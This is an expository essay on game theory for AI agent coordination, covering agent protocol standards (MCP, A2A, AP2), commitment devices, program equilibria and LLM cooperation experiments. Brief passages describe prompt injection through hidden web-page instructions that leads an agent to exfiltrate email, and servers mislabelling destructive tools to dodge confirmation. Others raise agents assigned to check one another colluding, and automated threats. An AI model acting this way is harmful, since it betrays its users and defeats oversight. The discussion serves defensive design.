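Both matching outcomes are equilibria and pass Lewis's test, so whichever standard the companies adopt will hold without outside enforcement. Both are also on the Pareto frontier, since moving from one to the other helps one company and hurts the other.

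If the two sides can't agree, they may end up in the game's third equilibrium, in which each picks a standard at random. Let p be the chance that Row uses its own standard. Column then gets 2p on average by adopting Row's standard and 3(1 − p) by keeping its own. These are equal when p is 0.6, and by the same reasoning Column also keeps its own standard 60 per cent of the time. The two match only when exactly one adopts the other's standard, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. Each side's expected payoff is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both used the other side's standard.

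Schelling put this game to people with dollar payoffs. If both said heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed, and a mismatch paid nothing. Of 22 people in each role, 16 A players and 15 B players chose heads. At those rates, a random pair would match 58 per cent of the time, and A players would average about $1.66 and B players about $1.25. Both figures exceed $1.20, although the B players barely gained. Most B players still chose heads, which favoured the A players, apparently only because heads comes first.

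Flipping a coin that both sides can see would do better still. If they agree to use Row's standard on heads and Column's on tails, each averages 2.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because each side does best by following it once the coin has landed.

Because a technical standard may last for years, the losing side may be tempted to hold out. In this game, refusing to give way for one round lowers a company's payoff by 2. If the other side then gives in, the company gains an extra 1 in every later round, so holding out yields a net gain if the standard lasts more than two further rounds. Both companies can make this calculation, so both may end up waiting for the other to give in.

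### How power decides which standard wins

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied such disputes between states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that the main problem in international communications was states' disagreement over where on the Pareto frontier to settle, not a failure to reach it. A powerful state could decide who took part, set the rules (including who moved first), or change the payoffs. In the game above, if Row moves first and can't reverse its choice, it uses its own standard and Column follows, which gives Row 3 and Column 2. Row could also threaten to shut Column out of a large market unless Column adopts Row's standard.

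Telecommunications was one of Krasner's cases. For decades, national telephone monopolies jointly provided international calls under arrangements that suited them. When the United States opened its own market to competition, its size put pressure on other countries to adjust. Weaker states did better in negotiations over the radio spectrum, where they had votes in the International Telecommunication Union and could cause interference if others ignored them. Krasner concluded that the distribution of power explained these arrangements better than any shared need to fix a market failure.

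Companies rather than states wrote the main standards for AI agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. It later launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers purchases that agents make for people. IBM merged its rival to A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A in August 2025. A company might do this if it expected to lose a standards contest and preferred sharing a rival's standard to having incompatible ones.

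The owners have since handed these protocols to industry bodies. A2A moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation argues that A2A's more than 150 backers include direct competitors, who would not all keep supporting the protocol if one company controlled it. The Agentic AI Foundation has 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

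Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. A donor has less power to rewrite the rules later but keeps the advantage of having moved first. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, points out that the donation also helps keep Google embedded in the field. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that now develops the payment specifications.

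No standard for agent payments has clearly won yet. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Within a week, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported on another standard, whose developers include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has also published a draft framework.

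Some companies are trying to connect the protocols instead of choosing between them. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes one such effort. A translator between standards changes the payoffs of the game. If both sides could keep their own standard and translation reduced each side's payoff by 0.5, each would get 2.5, and neither would have a reason to switch. This avoids the mismatch, but it also removes the pressure to settle on one standard.

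Public and international standards bodies started later. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme in February to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, met in Vienna in July to consider forming a working group on agent communication. The proposed group had no charter going into the meeting, and the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record only a non-binding show of hands.

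### Which rules need policing

How much enforcement an established standard needs depends on what an agent could gain by breaking it. Arthur Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two kinds of international regime, or set of rules that states agree to follow. In a coordination regime, states want to avoid the same bad outcome, such as radio stations drowning each other out. Once they have settled on a rule, no state gains by being the only one to break it. In a collaboration regime, such as an arms-control treaty, each state does best by cheating while the others comply, so the treaty has to define cheating and provide a way to detect it.

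When both players in the standards game use Row's standard, Column's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it alone switches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Dafoe and colleagues, an agent instead raises its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by abandoning mutual cooperation. A company that leaves a shared standard also wants others to notice and follow, whereas a cheat in a Prisoner's Dilemma would rather go unnoticed.

Duncan Snidal developed the comparison in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). More members tend to make a coordination regime more stable, because a member that leaves cuts itself off from more partners. More members make cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma harder to sustain. The same stability can lock everyone into a poor standard, and Snidal, like Stein, recognised that states may fight hard over which rule to adopt in the first place. (James Fearon later replied that agreements generally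 raise both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem.)

The many separate fields in an agent protocol do not all fall under the same kind of regime, because agents have a much stronger incentive to falsify some fields than others.

| Field | What it tells the other side | Who could gain from a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version (MCP and A2A) | Which edition of the rules to apply | Nobody, because the call fails |
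| Address (A2A) | Where to send work | An impostor that puts in its own address |
| Skills (A2A) | Which jobs the agent offers to do | An agent that wants more work than it can do well |
| Tool hints (MCP) | Whether a tool changes or deletes anything | A tool provider that wants to avoid a confirmation step |
| Task state (A2A) | How far the job has got | An agent whose owner gets paid on completion |
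| Artifact (A2A) | The result of the job | An agent that returns poor work in the right format |

### What MCP specifies

MCP connects an agent's software (the client) to servers that offer tools or data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. The current version is named for its release date, 28 July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers now plan two releases a year and aim to publish the next one on 30 March 2027.

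The Model Context Protocol fixes the format of requests and replies, and how a server lists its tools, documents and ready-made prompts. According to its *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries its own version number and a list of what the client can do, which earlier versions settled in an opening exchange. Optional extensions work only if both sides declare support for them. These rules are coordination in the strict sense, since a server that gets the format wrong only makes itself useless.

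MCP relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect, existing web standards for logging in and for granting a program limited access to an account. These can establish that a client has permission to use a server, but not that it will use that permission well.

A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, indicating whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. The defaults are pessimistic, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. A client might skip the confirmation step for a tool labelled read-only, which gives a dishonest server a reason to apply that label to a tool that deletes files.

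The maintainers discuss this in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, much as a robots.txt file can tell web crawlers to stay out but can't stop them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original review what use a client could make of a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers answer by separating hints from contracts. A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. A label that is valuable only when true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as access controls or a sandbox (a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach). This engineering rule is more or less Stein and Snidal's distinction.

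Even an accurate label on a single tool cannot describe the risk of combining it with other tools. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone, but if the same agent also reads web pages and can send messages, an attacker could hide instructions in a page that make the agent send out private email.

### What A2A specifies

A2A is for agents that know little about each other. It treats the other agent as opaque, so a client cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Version 1.0, the first stable version, dates from March 2026 and defines four main objects.

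An agent card describes an agent, its skills, how to reach it and how to log in. The card is at the same path on every agent's website, which makes that path a focal point by design. It also lists the connection methods the agent accepts, in order of preference, and a client uses the first one it supports. This rule settles a small standards game in favour of the agent that receives the work, because that agent's preferences determine the order. An agent can also support both the current protocol version and the older 0.3, in which case its owner does the work of maintaining compatibility and older clients don't have to change.

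A task is the unit of work, a message carries the text, files or data that the agents exchange about it, and an artifact holds whatever the task produces. A task can be received, in progress, waiting for input, waiting for authorisation, finished, failed, cancelled or refused. A ninth state is a technical placeholder.

These definitions should prevent a good deal of miscoordination. A client can tell a slow agent from one that is waiting for an answer, and it gets a specific error if it tries to cancel a finished job. But the working agent itself reports that a job is "completed", and the client can't see inside the agent. The client still has to inspect the result, because a correctly labelled artifact can contain a bad translation or an invented figure.

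An agent's owner can sign its card cryptographically so that a client can detect any later change. This helps against an impostor that copies a card and swaps in its own address. A signature doesn't show that the owner is honest, and Ghumare advises clients to verify it and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Ghumare also lists what A2A leaves out, including a standard registry of agents, a shared meaning for skill descriptions, and payment. Without shared meanings, the problem of the two drivers returns, since two agents can both advertise "route planning" but mean different jobs by it.

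Some of A2A's rules are mandatory, although the protocol has no penalties for breaking them. An agent whose card lists notifications as unsupported must refuse requests for them with a specific error. A pause for authorisation doesn't itself authorise anything, and permission a client gives during one pause doesn't automatically cover later requests. An agent could gain by ignoring this last rule, and the client would need its own access controls to stop it.

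### Signed mandates for payments

Payment protocols go further because money gives more people a reason to cheat. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. It defines two signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate authorises the agent to buy particular goods, and a payment mandate authorises it to pay for them.

When the user is present, the merchant first signs a checkout that fixes the items and the price. The user then reviews and approves the final purchase on a screen that no language model controls. The payment mandate contains a cryptographic hash of the merchant's checkout, so the agent can't apply the approval to a different basket without detection.

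When the user is away, the agent works from an open mandate, which contains limits the user signed in advance, such as a budget and allowed payment methods. The agent picks a purchase and signs a closed mandate for it with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against the limits on what the agent may buy, and the provider of the payment details checks the limits on payment. Ordinary code must do these checks, even if a language model runs the rest of the merchant's service. To stop the agent from using one permission for several purchases, AP2 forbids it from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one.

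These rules help willing parties understand each other, and they also make it harder for an agent to overspend, because any attempt to exceed its limits should be refused. The signed mandates and receipts make it hard for a user, merchant or agent to deny later what each approved. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, a companion standard from Mastercard and Google called Verifiable Intent turns the user's authorisation into evidence that a bank or card network can check for itself.

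AP2 provides evidence for disputes but leaves handling them to others, so enforcing a mandate depends on card networks, contracts and courts. AP2 also does not govern how agents bargain. In the failed sale between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, a signed limit equal to the good's full value to the buyer would have permitted every price that suited both sides, but it would not have helped the agents agree on one or stopped the seller from walking away. And a mandate does not show that the merchant described the goods truthfully or that the agent looked for the best offer.

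The obligations are also optional in at least one important setting. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, includes AP2 mandates as an extension that is active only if both the business and the platform declare support. A merchant that would rather not leave signed evidence can omit the extension. A large platform could refuse to deal with such merchants, but it would then be using the power Krasner described to decide who takes part.

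## Commitment devices, contracts and mediators

An AP2 mandate limits what a shopping agent can do with its user's money, and a merchant can rely on it because the agent cannot change it. Agents can also limit themselves to give others reason to believe their promises. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that abandoning it becomes impossible or leaves one worse off. A commitment is credible if other agents believe its maker will follow through. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists three devices that people already use: escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides have met their conditions; assurance contracts, which bind each signer only if enough others sign; and ordinary legal contracts. AI systems may be able to make some promises that people can't, such as to erase a secret after using it, because people can't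 forget on demand.

Cheap talk and conventions work through agents' beliefs, whereas a commitment removes an option or lowers its payoff. Even so, many commitments fail to produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, uses the following version of the game.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
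| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### One-sided and conditional commitments

A commitment by one agent can settle both Chicken and the Stag Hunt, because the other agent's best reply is an action that the committed agent wants. In Chicken, if one driver commits to going straight, the other does best by swerving. In the Stag Hunt, if Row commits to hunting stag, Column does best by joining in.

No unilateral commitment of this kind leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row binds itself to cooperate, Column still defects and Row gets 0. If Row binds itself to defect, Column defects and each gets 1, as they would have without any commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

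Row needs a conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if Column does. This commitment is easy to keep if Row acts second and can see what Column did. If both act at once, Row has to base its choice on something else, such as a commitment Column has made. Legal contracts work this way, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out, because each party's promise to honour the contract depends on the other party's promise to do the same. The paper's other example is price matching, which lets shops escape their dilemma but harms their customers. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, a shop that cuts its price wins no customers from the others, so each does best by charging the monopoly price.

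### Programs that read each other

Two conditional promises can also leave the outcome undetermined. If each agent will cooperate only if the other does, then mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their promises. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) makes such promises precise by expressing them as computer programs. Each player writes a program in an agreed language, and a computer runs both programs, each of which can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

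If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If Column submits something else, Row's program finds the mismatch and defects, which leaves Column with 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are less than 2, so Column would lose by switching, and so would Row. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. Comparing the texts does not require running either program, so there is no circularity. Defection is no longer dominant because Column's choice of program affects what Row's program does.

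Tennenholtz extends the idea to any game with finitely many players and actions. The shared program contains a strategy for each player and a punishment for any player that submits a different program. The punishment holds that player to its threat point, the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. Any set of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point can then be a program equilibrium.

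Being able to make binding promises does not settle which promises the players should make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1, so programs can sustain mutual cooperation, but also a lopsided deal in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three-quarters of the time. Row then averages 1.5 and Column 2.25, and Row accepts the deal because 1.5 is still better than 1.

Exact matching is also fragile. If two companies write the same rule with different variable names, their programs will defect against each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) credits the economist McAfee with an earlier program of the same kind, which has the same weakness.

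One way around this is to have programs look for proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

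Two copies of DupocBot also cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, as Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This result is less obvious, since each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Their argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this conditional statement, so by the theorem it can also prove P, and the programs find that proof. Programs of this kind don't need identical text to cooperate.

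*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses another approach, in which each program simulates the other to see what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its action. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and each level above copies it. Against a program that always defects, such a program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so the defector's average payoff is 1.1 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Simulation can work on programs that are too opaque to analyse, but with three or more players each simulation may start several others, and the number of simulations can grow out of control.

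AI agents seem well suited to these methods because they are software, but in 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights and on a prompt that its owner can change. An owner could also show one agent and run another, so the other side would need proof of which model it was facing. Partial transparency may still help. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive limited information about their opponents, and found that equilibria could sustain more cooperation when the programs had more information. They present this partly as a warning, because agents assigned to check one another could use the same information to collude.

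### Contracts, repetition and mediators

A contract can solve the dilemma without anyone reading code. Suppose both players agree that if one defects and the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator 1.5.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is now the dominant action. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 in the original game whatever the other player does. If both players cooperate, neither pays. The contract is only cheap talk, however, unless something can collect the payment, such as an escrow account that holds 1.5 from each player.

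Both players also have to be bound. If Row alone promises to pay Column 1.5 for cooperating, Column cooperates, but Row still does better by defecting. Each ends up with 1.5, which is better than 1 but worse than 2. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments which players promise separately do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore require the players to accept a contract before it takes effect, or build up the payments in steps. (The payments here come from the players. A designer who sets them from above is doing mechanism design.)

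Repeating the game can sustain cooperation without payments. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *d* of another, and that each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Cooperating is worth 2 a round, or 2/(1 − *d*) in total. Defecting now is worth 3 at once and 1 in each later round, or 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. At *d* = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. This fails if the players know which round is the last, because both would defect in it, leaving no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

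A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who asks it to, following a plan it published in advance. In this dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. If Column doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on Row's behalf, which is what Row would have done anyway. So delegating is never worse for Row than acting alone. Navigation software could mediate between drivers by coordinating the routes of those who let it choose.

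According to Tewolde and colleagues, cheap talk, one-sided commitment and correlated advice do not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In correlated advice, a third party recommends an action to each player. This can help two firms that each prefer their own standard to settle on one, as a coin flip they both see would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player raises its payoff by 1 by ignoring advice to cooperate. A mediator works because it takes the action itself instead of recommending one.

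### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of mechanism on language models: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. The simpler version shows the partner's recent rounds. The detailed version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' own earlier partners.

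They first proved that contracts, mediation, repetition and detailed reputation can each sustain the payoffs of any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. These payoffs are sustained in a subgame perfect equilibrium, one in which players would actually carry out their threats if the occasion arose. For simpler reputation, the proof gives only an ordinary Nash equilibrium. An agent that sees only the simpler record can't always tell whether its partner cheated someone or punished a cheat, so an agent that punishes may ruin its own reputation. The theorem does not rule out worse equilibria, including one where everyone keeps defecting.

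The experiments used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. All are older than today's leading models. They played four dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were those in the table at the start.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Equal prices pay both sellers that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both are at $2.
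- In the Public Goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. Each player does better by keeping its money, whatever the others do.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The second player gains by keeping everything, so the first has no reason to invest.

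Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 80 per cent and players saw the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning design.

The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

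| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public Goods | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Detailed reputation | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Simpler reputation | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in every game except Public Goods. Contracts did best on average, but mainly because of the Public Goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they did barely better than mediation, and in the Trust Game repetition did better. The number of players may explain why contracts had a larger advantage in Public Goods. A contract can charge just the player that doesn't contribute, while players in a repeated game can punish that player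 only by withholding their own contributions, which hurts everyone else too.

The averages also don't show how the gains were divided between agents. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays each player. Claude's figure varied a lot between runs, but an agent that agrees to bad terms can end up worse off under a contract that moves payoffs between agents.

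Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The share of the gain rose to 99 per cent or more with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 2 per cent with no mechanism. The models most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by what the other players would rationally do. This is good evidence that the mechanisms changed the models' incentives, since models that were simply disposed to cooperate should not have needed them and would have lost ground as users switched.

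The theorem does not predict how badly reputation did, because a mechanism can have a good equilibrium that its users fail to play. More detailed records were supposed to help, but models cooperated less when they had them. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt, in which the best possible payoff was 5. The models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.89 with detailed reputation and 4.96 with simpler reputation. The mechanisms that did worst in the dilemmas did best here. Contracts came last and were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, which each averaged about 3.5 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts were too complicated for the weaker models.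 The result gives limited support to matching the remedy to the failure, because these agents needed only a reason to expect the others to hunt stag, and payment terms gave them more to get wrong. However, the stronger models did well with contracts, and mediation and repetition helped in both kinds of game.

### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out terms over several steps. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour, and one player holds the red chips while the other holds the blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. In the main version, players can't swap chips directly. They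 can only promise to spend a chip on a partner's later move, and they can break that promise.

The researchers compared play without a contract to play under three kinds:

- A coded trading contract lists the squares that each player will pay for, and software makes the payments automatically. A player that can't pay scores zero.
- A plain-language trading contract keeps the negotiation as written, and a separate judge model decides whether it covers each move.
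- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from a player that reaches the goal to its partner.

They ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 80 boards. Both players needed help on 20 boards, one needed help on 40, and neither did on the other 20.

| Contract | Share of the maximum joint score | Games in which both finished | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
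| Points | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Coded trading | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Plain-language trading | 75% | 57% | 33% |

Coded trading contracts helped most. With them, players made 38 per cent fewer non-binding promises, but broke the ones they made about as often as they did without the contracts. A player may break a promise because it has run out of chips, so not every broken promise is a betrayal. In another version of the game, where players could swap chips on the spot, coded contracts raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 per cent of the maximum. This fits the theory that commitment devices help less when neither side has to go first and trust the other.

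On the boards where both players needed help, both finished in only 46 per cent of games with a plain-language contract, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with a coded one. Judging errors did not cause this, as the judge made only 3 in 1,155 approved moves. Both kinds of trading contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, although each player needed two chips from the other. Players with coded contracts then proposed 3.0 further deals per game, but those with plain-language contracts proposed only 1.4. When players with plain-language contracts turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for players with coded contracts. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as complete, which is a mistake about the plan more than a clash of interests.

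On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and left the stronger player's about the same. Only 6 per cent of those boards ended with both players doing better than they could have done alone, so the stronger player usually had little to gain from signing. It did better when it used its position to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer in negotiations over points, which brought it an average net gain of 7.4 points.

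In all of these results, models played against copies of themselves, and every model except GPT-4.1 was run once per board. Agents that behave differently from each other may find it harder to agree on terms.

### Threats, races and mistakes

A take-it-or-leave-it offer works better if its maker cannot back down, so the ability to make believable promises also strengthens demands. Suppose an attacker can make a victim lose 5 by losing 1 itself, and demands 3 to hold off. If the victim refuses, the attacker would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so the victim has reason to doubt it. If software will carry out the threat automatically, the victim must choose between losing 3 and losing 5, so it meets the demand. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which is more profitable if the criminals can prove that they will restore the data after payment.

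Reading another agent's code can also help or harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that simulating other agents can produce cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make everyone worse off by enabling new threats. Surrogate goals are one proposed remedy, since they redirect threats away from what the victim's principal values.

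Commitments to be generous are also risky, because others can exploit an agent that cannot adjust. Hammond and colleagues mention Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose bankruptcy some have blamed on its unlimited shrimp offer.

The victim of a threat could also commit to never giving in. If the attacker learns of this in time, threatening is pointless. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this problem for AI systems that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such a system makes threats when it expects them to work and gives in to credible threats when resisting would be worse, so whichever side commits first can largely control what the other does.

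In Chicken, this can hurt both sides. If one driver swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If they crash, both get 0. If neither commits and each picks at random with even odds, each averages 0.75. In a variant of the game, each driver decides whether to lock its steering wheel before it can see what the other has done.

| Payoff to one driver | The other locks its wheel | The other waits |
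|---|---|---|
| **Lock the wheel** | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Wait** | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Each driver wants to lock its wheel if the other waits, and to wait if the other locks, so they face the original problem again one step earlier. If nothing settles who should lock, the drivers may choose at random, and in that equilibrium each locks its wheel 60 per cent of the time. They then crash in 40 per cent of games instead of 25, and each gets an average payoff of 0.6. Both are worse off than if neither had the device, although it would help either driver if only that driver had it.

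What each agent knows matters more in such a race than clock time. In Kokotajlo's account, an agent moves "first" if the other learns of its commitment before making its own. Two agents with reasonable intentions can also commit without knowing about each other. Suppose each binds itself to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they take different formulas for fairness from bargaining theory. When they meet, each may see the other's ordinary demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

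Kokotajlo argues that the race discourages longer thinking, in reply to the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this and commit more carefully. All the agents would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He was not certain that the problem is a big one. The experiments in CoopEval and by Wyse and colleagues don't test it, because a contract took effect only after the agents agreed to it, so no agent could bind itself alone.

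*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent systems could avoid the problem by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. A compulsory waiting period might also help. Each agent would announce its commitment, see the others', and then decide whether to make its own binding. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight could then avoid a crash, although they would still have to settle which of them withdraws.

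Committing first can still be a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. It was meant to deter an attack, but a launch triggered by a false alarm could have been very hard to stop. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are credible only as long as no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to machines. Leaving a human in charge does not always prevent mistakes either. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

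Hammond and colleagues propose limiting where agents may make binding commitments, and cite existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. They also suggest research on commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Renegotiation would make mistakes easier to undo, but an agent that expects its partner to renegotiate has less reason to rely on its partner's promise. Reputation may be a safer basis for trust, if agents have lasting identities that others can check. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept its own losses each time and escape punishment afterwards.

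## Mechanism design and outside enforcement

Two agents that would both gain from a deal may fail to agree on terms, or may find terms that neither trusts the other to keep. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, traced wars between rational opponents to these two problems. He wrote about states, but his model applies to any two parties that can either settle or fight at a cost.

Suppose two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Because fighting reduces the total the parties receive, such splits exist under very broad conditions, so opposed interests alone cannot explain a fight.

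The parties may still fight because one of them has private information and gains by misstating it, or because one would have reason to break the agreement later, which is a commitment problem. Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided but finds this explanation less convincing, and Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems. For example, the parties could draw lots for an indivisible prize, but the loser might then fight for it anyway.

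### Why asking does not reveal the truth

Suppose Row makes a final demand, and fighting would cost Column either $20 or $5. Column knows which, but Row does not. Column will accept $30 if its costs are high, but needs at least $45 if they are low. Row can demand $55, which Column will accept in either case, or $70, which leads to a fight if Column's costs are low. If the chance of low costs is 25 per cent, demanding $70 brings Row $60 on average, so Row demands $70 and they fight a quarter of the time.

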